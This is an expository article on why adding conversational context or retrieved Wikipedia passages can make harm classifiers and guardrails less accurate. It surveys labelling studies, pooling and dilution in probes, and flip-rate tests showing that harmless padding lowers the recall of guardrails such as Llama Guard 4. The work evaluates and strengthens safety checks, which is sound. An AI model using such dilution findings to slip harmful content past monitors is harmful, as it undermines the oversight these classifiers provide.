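# Why More Conversational Context Can Make Harm Classifiers Less Accurate

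## What a harm classifier reads and how its mistakes are counted

A harm classifier is an automated system that labels text as harmful or harmless. Websites run classifiers on user comments. AI companies run them on people's requests to chatbots, the chatbots' replies, and the activity logs of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Most of this text comes from a longer exchange, so the classifier's developers have to decide how much of that exchange to supply along with the passage being judged. That passage is called the target, and everything else the classifier receives is the context. In several experiments, adding context did not improve classifiers or made them miss more harm, even though it ought to help, since a message such as "yes, go ahead" means little without the one before it.

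### Four kinds of classifier

The simplest kind of harm classifier is a trained toxicity model. Its developers train a fairly small neural network on thousands of texts that people have labelled, adjusting it until its scores match the labels. Scoring new text then takes little compute, but the model can only make distinctions that were present in those examples.

A guardrail is usually a full language model that screens what goes into or comes out of another AI system. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes input guardrails, which receive only a user's query, from output guardrails, which receive a reply and its query. Because language models produce words, a guardrail also needs a rule for turning words into a verdict. *DARWIN* (2026) lists the rules for six current guardrails. Meta's Llama Guard 3 writes "safe" or "unsafe". For Google's ShieldGemma,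 the tester compares the probability that the model's next word is "Yes" with the probability that it is "No", which gives a number as well as a verdict.

A probe is a small classifier whose input is not text but the activations of the model it monitors, which are the numbers that model computes internally while processing a conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with some 8 billion for a small separate language model.

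The last kind, the monitor, is a language model instructed to read an AI agent's transcript and report harmful actions. A transcript is the full record of the agent's session, including its messages, its calls to software tools and the results. Martin and Roger note in *Classifier Context Rot* that the transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, which is longer than most novels.

### What goes in, and what the label refers to

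Any of these classifiers may receive a single message, a request with its reply, a whole conversation or an agent transcript. An output-only classifier receives the reply without the request. The "exchange" classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic receive both, and check the reply in batches of tokens while the chatbot is still producing it. Most openly available guardrails check the reply only after it is finished, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which introduces one that gives a verdict at every token, before the rest of the reply has been generated.

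The choice also affects what "harmful" means. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, label whole conversations at Cisco because a reply that looks harmless alone can be harmful in context. They give each conversation one label for intent, meaning an attempt to cause or obtain harm, and another for content, meaning harmful material that actually appears. A user who asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harmful intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who asks for a summary of a forum thread shows no harmful intent, but the summary may contain abuse aimed at a real person. A company that wants to avoid showing abuse to its customers needs the content label, while a security team looking for repeat offenders needs the intent label. Two classifiers can therefore disagree about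 a conversation without either being wrong, and a figure for missed harm is hard to interpret without knowing which unit and label it refers to.

### Counting mistakes

A classifier can miss harm or raise a false alarm. Recall is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false negative rate is the share it misses, so the two sum to one. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags.

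Most classifiers output a score and flag any item that scores above a threshold the developer picks. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. To compare classifiers without picking a threshold, researchers often report ROC-AUC, the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

In use, however, a classifier runs at a single, usually strict, threshold. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT sessions. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. Plain accuracy, or an average over all thresholds, may not reflect performance at such settings. *Reasoning's Razor*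 (2025) found that letting safety classifiers reason before answering raised overall accuracy, but at a false positive rate of 1%, one classifier's recall fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. Comparisons of short and long context that rely on these overall measures could mislead in the same way.

Such strictness is needed because harm is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and that a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would correctly flag 8 harmful conversations and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones.

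| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

A reviewer who opens the roughly 108 flagged conversations finds 8 harmful ones, so the classifier's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 7%. Accuracy is misleading here because this classifier gets 99.0% of the conversations right, while a program that never flagged anything would get 99.9%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) makes the same point about agent records, where many correct negatives can keep accuracy high even when substantial risk is missed.

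One harmful conversation in a thousand is a realistic base rate, though it may be too high for some harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages and signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05%. Berlin and Swanda measured 0.88% for harassment in production traffic. These differences matter a great deal to the reviewer because precision depends on the base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, but only 8.3% if 0.1% are, while ROC-AUC stays the same. At the lower base rate, false positives would have to fall tenfold to bring precision back to 47.4%.

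Test sets often reverse these proportions. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), 5,761 of the 6,361 test items are harmful. A small trained classifier had a recall of 77.1%, a false positive rate of 10.3% and a precision of 98.6%. Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 73.6% and a false positive rate of 4.8%. If the small classifier kept its two error rates on the 10,000 conversations above, it would produce about 8 correct flags and more than 1,000 false ones, a precision below 1%. Precision changes with the mix of harmful and harmless items, even though recall and the false positive rate stay the same if the items themselves are similar. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, therefore recalculates precision for assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

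### Why added context should do no harm

There is a simple mathematical argument that more information cannot hurt. *Pre-Selection of Independent Binary Features* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues, 2012), a paper on diagnosing a disease of sheep, proves this for yes-or-no observations and notes that textbooks tend to take it for granted.

Fix a particular target text. Let *a* be the probability that this text turns up and is harmful, and *b* the probability that it turns up and is harmless. The ideal classifier knows both numbers, picks the label with the larger one, and errs with probability min(*a*, *b*). Now add one fact about the context, say whether the user mentioned a weapon earlier. Let this fact hold with probability *c* in the harmful cases and *d* in the harmless ones. The ideal classifier can now choose a label separately for each answer, and its error becomes

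min(*ac*, *bd*) + min(*a*(1 − *c*), *b*(1 − *d*)).

The left-hand term is at most *ac* and the right-hand term at most *a*(1 − *c*), so the sum is at most *a*. By the same reasoning, it is at most *b*. The new error therefore cannot exceed the old error, min(*a*, *b*). With figures from Kuncheva and colleagues, *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.7, *c* = 0.15 and *d* = 0.75, the error falls from 0.30 to 0.22. If the fact is useless, so that *c* equals *d*, the error does not change. One can treat a conversation as a long series of such facts and repeat the argument for each.

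All of this assumes a classifier that knows the true probabilities. The result fails for trained classifiers, which have only estimates from a finite set of examples. Kuncheva and colleagues describe the "peaking phenomenon", in which error falls as observations are added, reaches a minimum and then rises, because the estimates are imperfect. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, describes the same U-shaped curve. Peaking can appear even when the training examples resemble the cases the classifier is later used on. Harm classifiers often lack that resemblance because they are trained on short texts and then used on long ones.

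### A classifier that averages

A toy classifier can show the failure. It gives every word a harm score between 0 and 1 and flags the text if the average exceeds 0.5. It flags a ten-word message that averages 0.9. If thirty harmless words scoring 0.1 each are added before the message, the total is 9 + 3 = 12 over forty words, the average falls to 0.3, and the classifier misses the harm, even though the original ten words have the same scores as before. Ten added words would have been enough, since they lower the average to exactly 0.5. An ideal classifier would ignore the thirty harmless words, but averaging gives them three quarters of the weight. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch the long text, but it would also flag any short text that averages 0.3.

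Combining many scores into one is called pooling, and this classifier uses mean pooling. A harmful passage therefore affects the result less as its share of the input shrinks. This is called dilution, and *LongGuard* (2026) distinguishes it from the effect of length itself. Maximum pooling avoids dilution because it keeps only the highest score, and at least one of the ten words scores 0.9 or more, whatever surrounds it. But it causes more false alarms. Suppose each harmless word has a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others. Maximum pooling would then flag a harmless text of 40 words about 4% of the time, and one of 4,000 words about 98% of the time.

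Real probes show the same trade-off. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe with mean pooling, which is the toy classifier with activations in place of words. It missed 13.69% of short attack prompts and 99.13% of harmful requests placed among whole code repositories. They also tested a linear probe that takes the maximum of a running average weighted toward recent tokens. Misses on the long attacks fell to 1.73%, but false positives rose from 0.5% to 13.55% on long harmless prompts and from 8.20% to 75.41% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Changing the pooling rule mostly exchanged missed attacks for false positives. To limit false positives, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on averages over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one token with an unusually high score would not cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

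### Does the label change, or only the verdict?

The thirty words in the toy example had no bearing on whether the message was harmful, but context often does. "What time does she usually leave work?" is an ordinary question from someone planning a surprise party and an alarming one after twenty messages of rage at a former partner. Suppose one in fifty such questions comes from an alarming conversation. A classifier that receives only the question must treat all fifty alike, so it will be wrong at least once in fifty, however well it is trained. It needs the rest of the conversation to tell the cases apart. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes such requests, which look ordinary until one reads them alongside earlier signs of distress or harmful intent.

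People easily confuse the question of whether context changes the correct label, which depends on the text and the definition of harm, with the question of whether a particular classifier uses context well. A 2020 study of toxicity in Wikipedia comments examined both. She et al. test the classifier's use of context separately by adding harmless retrieved documents to a query. These documents don't change whether the query is safe, so a guardrail that changes its verdict is inconsistent. With the question about leaving work, however, a changed verdict may be what the developer wants.

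The labels in a test therefore have to come from people who saw the relevant context. If annotators read only the question about leaving work and marked it harmless, but a classifier read the whole conversation and flagged the question, the flag would count as a false alarm.

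## Deciding whether the right label depends on the conversation

Before giving a harm classifier more of the conversation, its developer can measure how often the added context changes people's judgments of harm. Most studies of this question use social media and discussion pages, where the target is a single comment and the context is usually its parent, the comment it replies to.

### How often people change their label

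Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, found no published figures on how often the parent comment changes people's labels, so they ran a small experiment. They gave 250 random comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles to two separate groups of paid online workers. One group read only the comment, and the other also read the parent comment and the title of the discussion. Three workers in each group judged each comment, and the researchers averaged the three judgments and rounded the result to yes or no to get the label.

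The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine became toxic with context and four became non-toxic, so the number of toxic comments rose from 11 to 16. In preliminary trials the team had shown workers all the preceding comments, but the workers tended to ignore the context completely. The team therefore showed only the parent and the title, and forced workers to read the parent by asking whether it was less, more or equally toxic.

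Labels that depend on context can be rare overall but common among harmful comments. The two groups' labels differed for only 5.2% of the 250 comments, most of which were harmless with or without the parent. But of the 16 comments that were toxic in context, nine had looked harmless alone. A classifier that perfectly copied the labels of the group without context would therefore have an accuracy of 94.8% but a recall of only 7 in 16, or 44%.

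These counts are too small to rely on. With 13 changes in 250, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. Some of the 13 may also have nothing to do with context, because two groups of three workers will sometimes disagree about a borderline comment even when both read the same text. Suppose 30% of all workers would call a comment toxic. Three random workers would then reach a toxic majority about 22% of the time, and two such groups would give the comment different labels about 34% of the time.

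*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) used 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of reader comments on news sites. The archive already had labels from people who saw each comment alone. The team hired five new workers per comment and showed them the parent comment too. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7% of the comments, which is close to the Wikipedia figure. Context had raised the number of toxic labels in the Wikipedia experiment, but here the share of workers who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of the comments and rose for only 9.6%. "Keep the hell out", for example, sounds hostile alone, but the parent comment was a request for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". Xenos and colleagues nonetheless describe the fall as consistent with the Wikipedia experiment.

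Part of the fall may come from the change of raters. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) counts a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters do. By that rule, the original raters found 7.2% of these comments toxic and the new raters found 1.2%. The new raters never labelled the comments without the parent comment, so the effect of showing the parent can't be separated from the effect of changing raters.

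Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, avoided this problem by having the same pool of workers label 8,018 tweets twice, first with the preceding tweets in view and about three months later without them. The workers labelled 18% of the tweets abusive when they saw them alone and 10% when they saw them in context. With context, the number of abusive labels was 42% lower for tweets with one preceding tweet and 56% lower for those with six or more. Swearing seems to explain much of this difference. The correlation between containing a swear word and being labelled abusive was 0.77 for tweets alone and 0.39 in context, where the thread often showed that friends were joking.

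*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia, 2021) examines the 1,070 tweets whose label had changed, 81% of them from toxic to non-toxic. One author judged the reason for each change. In 55% of cases the context was needed, in 31% the workers had made a mistake in one of the two rounds, and in 14% the tweet was so unclear that either label was arbitrary. By this estimate, the right label depended on the thread for about 590 of the 8,018 tweets, or 7%, compared with the 13% whose labels changed. In a closer look at 250 cases, most of the tweets that became non-toxic had a neutral context, and many used swear words only for emphasis. Those that became toxic more often followed a negative exchange, and some were sarcastic.

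Whether context makes a label more or less toxic seems to vary with the platform and the subject. Hostile comments may be politely worded more often on Wikipedia than on Twitter, where swearing between friends is common. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) studied posts about eight identity groups and found that adding context changed labels from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and mostly from toxic to harmless for the other five groups. The rate of label changes on one platform is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

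### Whether classifiers gained from the context

Pavlopoulos and colleagues needed far more than 250 comments to train classifiers. Workers labelled 10,000 Wikipedia comments without context and a different 10,000 with the parent comment and discussion title. They marked 0.6% of the first set as toxic and 1.5% of the second. Having two separate groups of workers label the same comments would have been a better design, but each group would have had only about 20 workers, and the work went too slowly.

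The team trained two kinds of neural network on these labels. The first was a BiLSTM, a fairly simple network that reads text in both directions. The second was BERT, a larger language model that Google had already trained on general text. They supplied the parent in two ways. One method used a separate BiLSTM to turn the parent into a list of numbers, which the final layers combined with a similar list for the target. The other gave BERT both texts joined together, with a marker between them.

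They also tested two classifiers trained without context on much larger collections. These were Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, trained on millions of comments, and BERT, trained on 100,000 Civil Comments. The team left their training unchanged and joined the parent to the target only at test time. All tests used labels from workers who had seen the context. The table gives the average ROC-AUC over five random splits of the data.

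| Classifier and training labels | Target only | Parent in a separate network | Parent joined to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, labels made without context | 0.565 | 0.561 | – |
| BiLSTM, labels made in context | 0.564 | 0.580 | – |
| BERT, labels made without context | 0.759 | 0.746 | 0.733 |
| BERT, labels made in context | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.735 |
| BERT, 100,000 Civil Comments | 0.781 | – | 0.817 |
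| Perspective | 0.793 | – | 0.819 |

The standard errors range from 0.013 to 0.039, so the small changes in the first four rows could easily be noise. ROC-AUC rose by 0.036 and 0.026 for the two strongest classifiers, which had more training data, but neither increase was statistically significant. Each test split contained only about 30 toxic comments, which makes any ROC-AUC imprecise. The experiment therefore shows no reliable benefit from context, but it does not show that context does harm either.

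Pavlopoulos and colleagues suspected that context-sensitive comments were too rare for the classifiers to learn from or to affect the score much. When such comments are rare, adding context can even increase the total number of errors. Suppose 52 of 1,000 comments have a label that depends on context, and a classifier that reads only the target comment gets those 52 wrong and the other 948 right. With the parent comment added, it gets all 52 right, but the extra text causes errors on 6% of the other 948, which is 57 comments. The total rises from 52 errors to 57.

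The break-even point is 52/948, or 5.5%. If the classifier corrects only half of the 52, the break-even point drops to 2.7%. In general, let *s* be the share of items whose label depends on context, *g* the net share of those items that context corrects, and *l* the net share of the remaining items that it spoils. Context reduces total error only if

*s* × *g* > (1 − *s*) × *l*.

When *s* is about 5%, irrelevant text must have almost no effect on the classifier's verdicts. Developers can test this separately by measuring the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change when they add harmless text.

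Minimising total error may be the wrong goal, however. In the proportions of the Wikipedia sample, 36 of the 52 corrections would catch missed toxic comments and 16 would remove false alarms. Most of the 57 new errors would be false alarms, because most comments are harmless. A moderation team that worries more about missed abuse than wasted reviews might well accept that exchange.

Xenos and colleagues tested whether context helps a classifier on context-sensitive comments. They ran Perspective on their 10,000 comments with and without the parent comment, and compared its scores with the share of workers who called each comment toxic in context. Including the parent made no visible difference to the average error over all comments, but the error was clearly smaller on comments whose ratings with and without context differed by at least 20 percentage points.

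This fits the idea that rarity had hidden the benefit, but it doesn't show that Perspective used the parent comment's meaning. Context mostly lowered people's ratings in this dataset, so anything that lowered Perspective's score, including dilution by a mild parent, would have brought it closer to theirs. Comparing Perspective's errors when given the real parents with its errors when given unrelated ones of similar length and tone would help separate the two explanations.

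Menini and colleagues reported a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Their BERT classifier's F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for abusive tweets was 0.83 when both the classifier and the workers who labeled the tweets saw only the tweets, and between 0.55 and 0.57 when both saw the thread. Recall fell from 87% to about 51%. A large gap remained after they gave both datasets the same number of abusive tweets. The labels changed along with the input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added text, although *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites the study as evidence that generic context often has little or negative effect. The labels made in context are probably harder to predict from any input, because swear words are less predictive of them.

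A clean test keeps the in-context labels and varies only what the classifier reads. Anuchitanukul and colleagues ran this test on the same tweets, after removing the arbitrary cases and correcting labels they considered wrong. BERT's F1 was 0.403 with the tweet alone and 0.383 with the thread joined to it. So most of the drop that Menini and colleagues saw seems to come from the harder labels, and only a little from the added text.

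They repeated the test on five other collections of conversations and on two subsets of context-dependent cases. Simply joining the context to the target scored lower than using the target alone in seven of the eight comparisons. The largest fall, from 0.803 to 0.669, was on hate speech from Reddit. One reason they give is that the joined text was often longer than BERT accepts, so part of it was cut off.

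Length probably isn't the whole explanation. On tweets whose label changed when annotators saw the thread, adding the thread to the classifier's input barely changed F1, which was 0.195 with the thread and 0.194 without it. The classifier wrongly flagged 78% of the harmless tweets in this group when it read the thread, compared with 71% when it read the tweet alone. The tweets and threads were short, but the classifier still did not use the context that had changed the annotators' labels.

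Anuchitanukul and colleagues concluded that the problem was simply joining the context to the target, and built three models that process the two separately. The best of the three scored higher than a model given only the target on every test set, though usually by less than 0.03, and choosing it after seeing the results overstates its advantage. The gain was larger on a set of abusive Reddit posts that annotators had marked as needing context, where F1 rose from 0.562 to 0.681. Every post in that set is abusive, so F1 depends only on recall, and these scores imply that recall rose from about 39% to 52%. The same model also scored slightly higher than the target-only model on the full Reddit collection, so it probably did not achieve this gain just by flagging more posts of every kind.

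In another experiment, they trained a model only on artificial examples designed so that the context decides the label. Compared with the same model trained on real tweets, it had a higher F1 on the tweets with changed labels (0.449 versus 0.220) but a lower F1 on the full test set (0.237 versus 0.413). Much as in the arithmetic above, training on these examples made the model better at the cases that depend on context but worse overall.

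*Leveraging LLMs* lists three studies that found clearer gains from context, given here as F1 points on a scale of 100. Gao and Huang (2017) raised F1 by 5 points by adding usernames and article titles to comments on news stories. Markov and Daelemans (2022) added earlier replies to Facebook comments, which raised F1 by 6 points in detecting whom the hate speech was aimed at. Pérez and colleagues (2023) added article titles and earlier comments, which raised F1 by 2 points on a yes-or-no label and by 6 when the classifier had to choose among several classes. Context may help more with identifying targets and choosing among classes because the comment alone can leave those more detailed questions unanswered.

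*Context Matters* (2025) tested four classification models on pairs of tweets and found that they improved substantially when they received features of the parent tweet as well as the reply. Results for conversations with chatbots are mixed. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a paper on users' abuse of chatbots, two simple classifiers got worse as the researchers added more turns, possibly because there was too little data for the longer inputs. The same paper notes that Dinan and colleagues (2019) had improved detection with five turns of context.

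### Tests with large language models

Most of these classifiers are small by current standards, and many were trained on a few thousand examples. A large language model can follow an instruction to treat the parent message as background, so we might expect it to do better.

Suvarna and colleagues tested general language models and moderation tools on short statements about identity groups. For some of the statements, GPT-4o had written an earlier comment and a follow-up, and members of the group concerned had labelled the result. GPT-4o's accuracy was 67.9% on the whole test set and 64.2% on the statements with context. OpenAI's moderation service went from 63.6% to 61.1%, and all the other models they tested also scored lower on the statements with context. A Llama model they had trained on similar examples had the smallest drop, from 75.2% to 74.5%. However, the whole test set includes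 statements that never had any context, so the two figures for each model cover different sets of statements. The results show that statements with context are harder to classify, but not that a classifier would do better on the same statements without it.

Yue and Vance had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 label the same 980,520 replies from Civil Comments twice, once alone and once with the parent comment and an instruction to rate only the reply. With the parent comment, the share it flagged rose from 22.4% to 30.9%, and its agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.25 to 0.18. Agreement also fell for Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 0.23 to 0.20, but hardly changed for the open models Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1.

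The people who assigned those labels had not seen the parent, so a fall in agreement could mean that Haiku noticed something they missed. The comments that Xenos and colleagues relabelled make this unlikely. People who saw the parent called 1.2% of them toxic, while Haiku, also shown the parent, flagged 30.4%. Even if Haiku caught every toxic comment, it wrongly flagged at least 29 of every 100 comments, as judged by people with the same information.

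One cause is a surface cue, the word "you". Reading comments alone, Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic ones that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku also flagged comments more often the deeper they sat in a thread, a pattern the human labels did not support. Adding the parent comment strengthened this tendency, even though the parent shows whom "you" refers to and that the comment is an ordinary reply. Yue and Vance then took the replies where either comment contained "you" and changed it to "they" in both. This removed only a quarter of the effect, so Haiku must have been reacting to more than the pronoun.

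Showing the parent comment could also lead models to miss harm. With the parent in view, Haiku flagged 69% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 73% of toxic replies to civil ones. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B flagged 17% and 27%. Haiku had no such gap without the parent, so seeing a toxic parent apparently makes these models less likely to flag a toxic reply. Seeing the parent had the opposite effect on people. They were 2.48 times as likely to call a reply toxic if it answered a toxic comment when they couldn't see the parent, and 3.36 times as likely when they could. These findings matter because Perspective shuts down at the end of 2026, and Yue and Vance expect language models to replace it.

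### A procedure for labelling

Developers can measure context dependence on their own platform by combining the better parts of these studies. They should draw a random sample of real traffic and have three separate groups of annotators from the same pool label every item. Two groups see only the target, and the third also sees the context. Comparing the first two groups shows how often labels differ just because the annotators differ. If those two groups disagree on 3% of items, and the group with context disagrees with each of them on 8%, context accounts for roughly 5 percentage points of the disagreement.

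Annotators should see the same context the classifier will receive. In the Wikipedia experiment, they also saw the discussion title, which the classifiers never got. Annotators also need a reason to read the context, such as a question about whether the parent was more or less toxic. In a follow-up, Xenos and colleagues asked whether the parent had been helpful, and the answers give a separate sign of which items depend on it.

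If context changes 5% of labels, a developer needs about 2,000 items to find 100 that change. To find them with less labeling, Xenos and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict, from the target comment alone, how much seeing the parent comment would change people's ratings. They counted a comment as context-sensitive if the ratings differed by more than their combined standard errors, a looser test than a changed yes-or-no label. Of 250 comments the model picked, 39.6% were context-sensitive, compared with 17.2% of 250 random ones. Such a model can supply more test cases, but the rate has to come from the random sample. New annotators should also check the selected items, since some labels will have changed by chance.

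The developer then runs the classifier on the same items with and without context and scores both runs against the labels made in context. The results give recall and the false positive rate separately for context-sensitive items and for the rest. Suppose that adding context cuts the error on context-sensitive items from 90% to 50% but raises it on all others from 4% to 7%. If 5.2% of a platform's items are context-sensitive, total error rises from 8.5% to 9.2%, so the classifier does better without context. If 20% are context-sensitive, total error falls from 21.2% to 15.6%.

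## Testing whether harmless added text changes the verdict

A paired test measures how often irrelevant text changes a classifier's verdict. The tester runs the classifier on a target alone, then again with added text that should not alter the label, and compares the two verdicts. Since the target is the same both times, any difference must come from the added text or from randomness in the classifier.

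The method comes from software testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted it for language software and called it an "invariance test". In one test, they added random web addresses and usernames to tweets about airlines, then ran five programs that rate a text as positive or negative. Depending on the program, 7.4% to 24.8% of the ratings failed the test. The tweets needed no labels, because the test only compares a program's outputs with each other. *MTTM* (2023) used related tests on commercial moderation software, altering a few words of toxic texts.

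She and colleagues call a changed verdict a flip. A negative flip goes from right to wrong and a positive flip from wrong to right. The flip rate alone doesn't tell a developer whether the classifier got worse. If 100 of 1,000 harmful messages flip and every flip is negative, recall falls by 10 points. If 50 flip each way, recall stays the same, yet the flip rate is 10% in both cases. On a set of harmful items with flip rate *f*, of which a share *q* is negative,

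rise in false negative rate = *f* × *q* − *f* × (1 − *q*) = *f* × (2*q* − 1).

Published flip rates are not directly comparable because researchers divide by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which compares old and new versions of a model, reports negative flips as a share of all items. She et al. report them as a share of all flips. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports the share of initially correct verdicts that flip. Suppose a classifier catches 800 of 1,000 harmful messages, and added text then causes 90 negative flips and 10 positive ones. The negative flips are 9% of all messages, 90% of all flips and about 11% of the initially correct verdicts.

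### Wikipedia passages added to harmful queries

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to the user's question and the system adds them to the prompt along with the question. A guardrail that checks the whole prompt therefore processes the passages too.

She and colleagues tested five guardrails in this setting: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. The last two are open general language models from OpenAI, which the team turned into guardrails with Llama Guard's instructions. The team took 6,795 harmful queries from seven public test sets and added to each the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia, using BM25, a search program that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The set-up follows An, Zhang and Dredze's *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, which found that even a safe chatbot given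 safe documents can produce unsafe answers, so retrieval may make a guardrail more necessary while also making it less reliable.

One test of input guardrails compared the verdict on the query alone with the verdict on the query plus passages. On average, 10.9% of verdicts flipped, from about 3% for the most stable guardrail to 24% for Llama Guard 4. About 72% of the flips were negative, and the false negative rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. Both GPT-oss models flipped less often than any Llama Guard model.

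The output test used 54,179 answers that eight language models had written to the queries with passages. Each guardrail judged every answer twice, once with the plain query and once with the query and its passages. On average, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. The answers had no safety labels, so the team inspected 200 random flips by hand, 40 for each guardrail, and judged 63.5% of them negative, meaning that a correct verdict had become wrong. On answers to harmful queries, the negative share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4, based on only 30 flips for each guardrail. GPT-oss-20B flipped on about 15% of answers, and 73% of its inspected flips were negative, so the passages lowered its accuracy by roughly 7 points. For Llama Guard 3, the passages apparently corrected more verdicts than they made wrong.

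A guardrail that was steady on inputs was not always steady on outputs. GPT-oss-20B was the second steadiest guardrail on inputs and the least steady on outputs. Flip rates on outputs also depended on which model had written the answer. Answers from Google's Gemma 7B produced the fewest flips in Llama Guard 2 and 4 but the most in GPT-oss-20B. A developer therefore can't assume that a flip rate measured in one role, or on one chatbot's answers, will hold for another.

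### From flips to missed harm

Llama Guard 4 had the worst result on inputs. Adding the harmless passages changed its verdict on about 240 of every 1,000 harmful queries. Of these, it now missed about 216 (roughly 90%) that it had caught before, and caught about 24 that it had missed. Its recall therefore fell by about 19 points, a net loss of about 192 queries per 1,000.

Applied to the averages for all five guardrails, the same calculation gives 10.9 × (2 × 0.72 − 1), or 4.8 points, but the false negative rate rose by 7.3. The formula multiplies the flip rate by a term that depends on the negative share, and an average of products equals the product of the averages only when the two quantities are uncorrelated. Here the guardrails that flipped more also tended to have a larger share of flips in the wrong direction, so the change has to be calculated for each guardrail before averaging.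 For example, suppose one guardrail has 24% flips, of which 90% are negative, and another has 4% flips, of which 54% are negative. Their false negative rates rise by 19.2 and 0.3 points, an average of 9.8, but putting their average flip rate (14%) and average negative share (72%) into the formula gives only 6.2.

All this assumes that the added passages don't change the correct label. That seems safe for input guardrails. It is less clear for output guardrails, because an answer that repeats a passage may look less serious to someone who can see that the information is already on Wikipedia. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) distinguishes documents that contain the answer to a harmful question from documents that are only on the same topic. Documents that are only on the same topic are the better choice for a paired test of output guardrails.

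### Amount, topic and wording of the added text

She and colleagues varied the number of passages from one to ten. Most of the flips already occurred with one passage. For input guardrails, the flip rate rose only slightly with more passages, and Llama Guard 4 was the most sensitive. For output guardrails, GPT-oss-20B's flip rate rose from 12.4% with one passage to 15.5% with eight, while the others rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

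The amount of text may still matter. Each passage has at least 1,000 characters, so a 100-character query makes up at most 9% of the text with one passage and 2% with five. The first passage reduces the query's share the most. It also comes with a template that tells the chatbot to answer from its own knowledge and the documents supplied. This wording may cause some of the flips, and running the guardrail on the template with no passages in it would show how many.

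The relevance of the added passages had a modest effect. When the team replaced the matching passages with five random ones, Llama Guard 3 and both GPT-oss models flipped less often on inputs, while Llama Guard 4 flipped more often and Llama Guard 2 slightly more often. Output flip rates fell by 1.4 to 2.6 points for every guardrail except GPT-oss-120B. The team suggests that related text distracts a guardrail from the query or answer it should be judging. Switching from BM25 to Contriever, a neural search program, also lowered most flip rates, but a significant number of flips remained.

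The guardrails are instructed to judge the last user message, which includes the added passages. A guardrail that flags a harmless question because of a passage about a massacre is arguably following its instructions. This does not justify the negative flips on harmful queries, because those messages still contain the harmful requests.

### A lean towards "safe"

The team repeated the test on 1,569 harmless queries from two collections designed to catch systems that refuse too much. With five passages added, about 14% of input verdicts flipped, and false positives fell. The passages shifted verdicts towards "safe", much as raising the threshold would, so guardrails missed more harmful queries and flagged fewer harmless ones. A developer who tested only the harmless queries would conclude that the passages had improved the guardrails.

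The lean towards "safe" may also explain why Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict more often than any other guardrail on harmful queries and less often than any other on harmless ones. If a guardrail already labels most harmless queries "safe", the lean doesn't change those verdicts.

However, a raised threshold can't fully explain the flips. If the passages only lowered scores, no harmful query could go from "safe" to "unsafe", but on average about 28% of the flips went that way, so the passages must also have raised some scores. Where a guardrail gives a score, a developer could set a lower threshold for inputs with passages. This would correct a uniform drop in scores, but not changes that vary from query to query. Llama Guard 4 would probably benefit most, because only a tenth of its flips went from "safe" to "unsafe".

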